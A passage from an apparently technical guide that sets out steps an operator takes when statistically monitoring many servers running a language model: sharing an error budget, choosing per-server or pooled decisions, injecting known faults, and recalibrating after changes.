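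3. The operator fixes an error budget for the whole monitoring period and all servers together. If 1,000 servers share one calibration set and each has its own sequential monitor, raising the alarm threshold from 200 to 200,000 keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1%. Evidence grows by multiplication, so this costs less time than it might seem. A deviation that raises an event's rate from 5% to 20% would take about 101 responses to detect, compared with 52 before.

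4. The operator chooses the unit of decision to match the fault. A damaged chip affects one server, so combining its outputs with those of 999 healthy servers would hide the problem. A model substitution may affect the whole service, and combining servers then finds it sooner. For the invoice assistant, the supplier-list rule still needs a verdict on every payment, because a wrong account number in one response barely changes the accumulated evidence.

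5. The operator injects known faults, such as a coarser copy of the model, a wrong temperature or a small share of altered tokens. With the threshold already fixed, these tests measure the miss rate and the time to detection. They should include faults small enough to escape, so that the operator knows roughly where detection stops.

6. The operator recalibrates after any change to the model, software, hardware or typical prompts. The new honest responses must come from a server that the operator has independent reason to trust. Each recalibration also uses up part of the error budget. If an operator restarts a monitor with a 1% limit after each of ten updates, the total chance of a false alarm can approach 10%.
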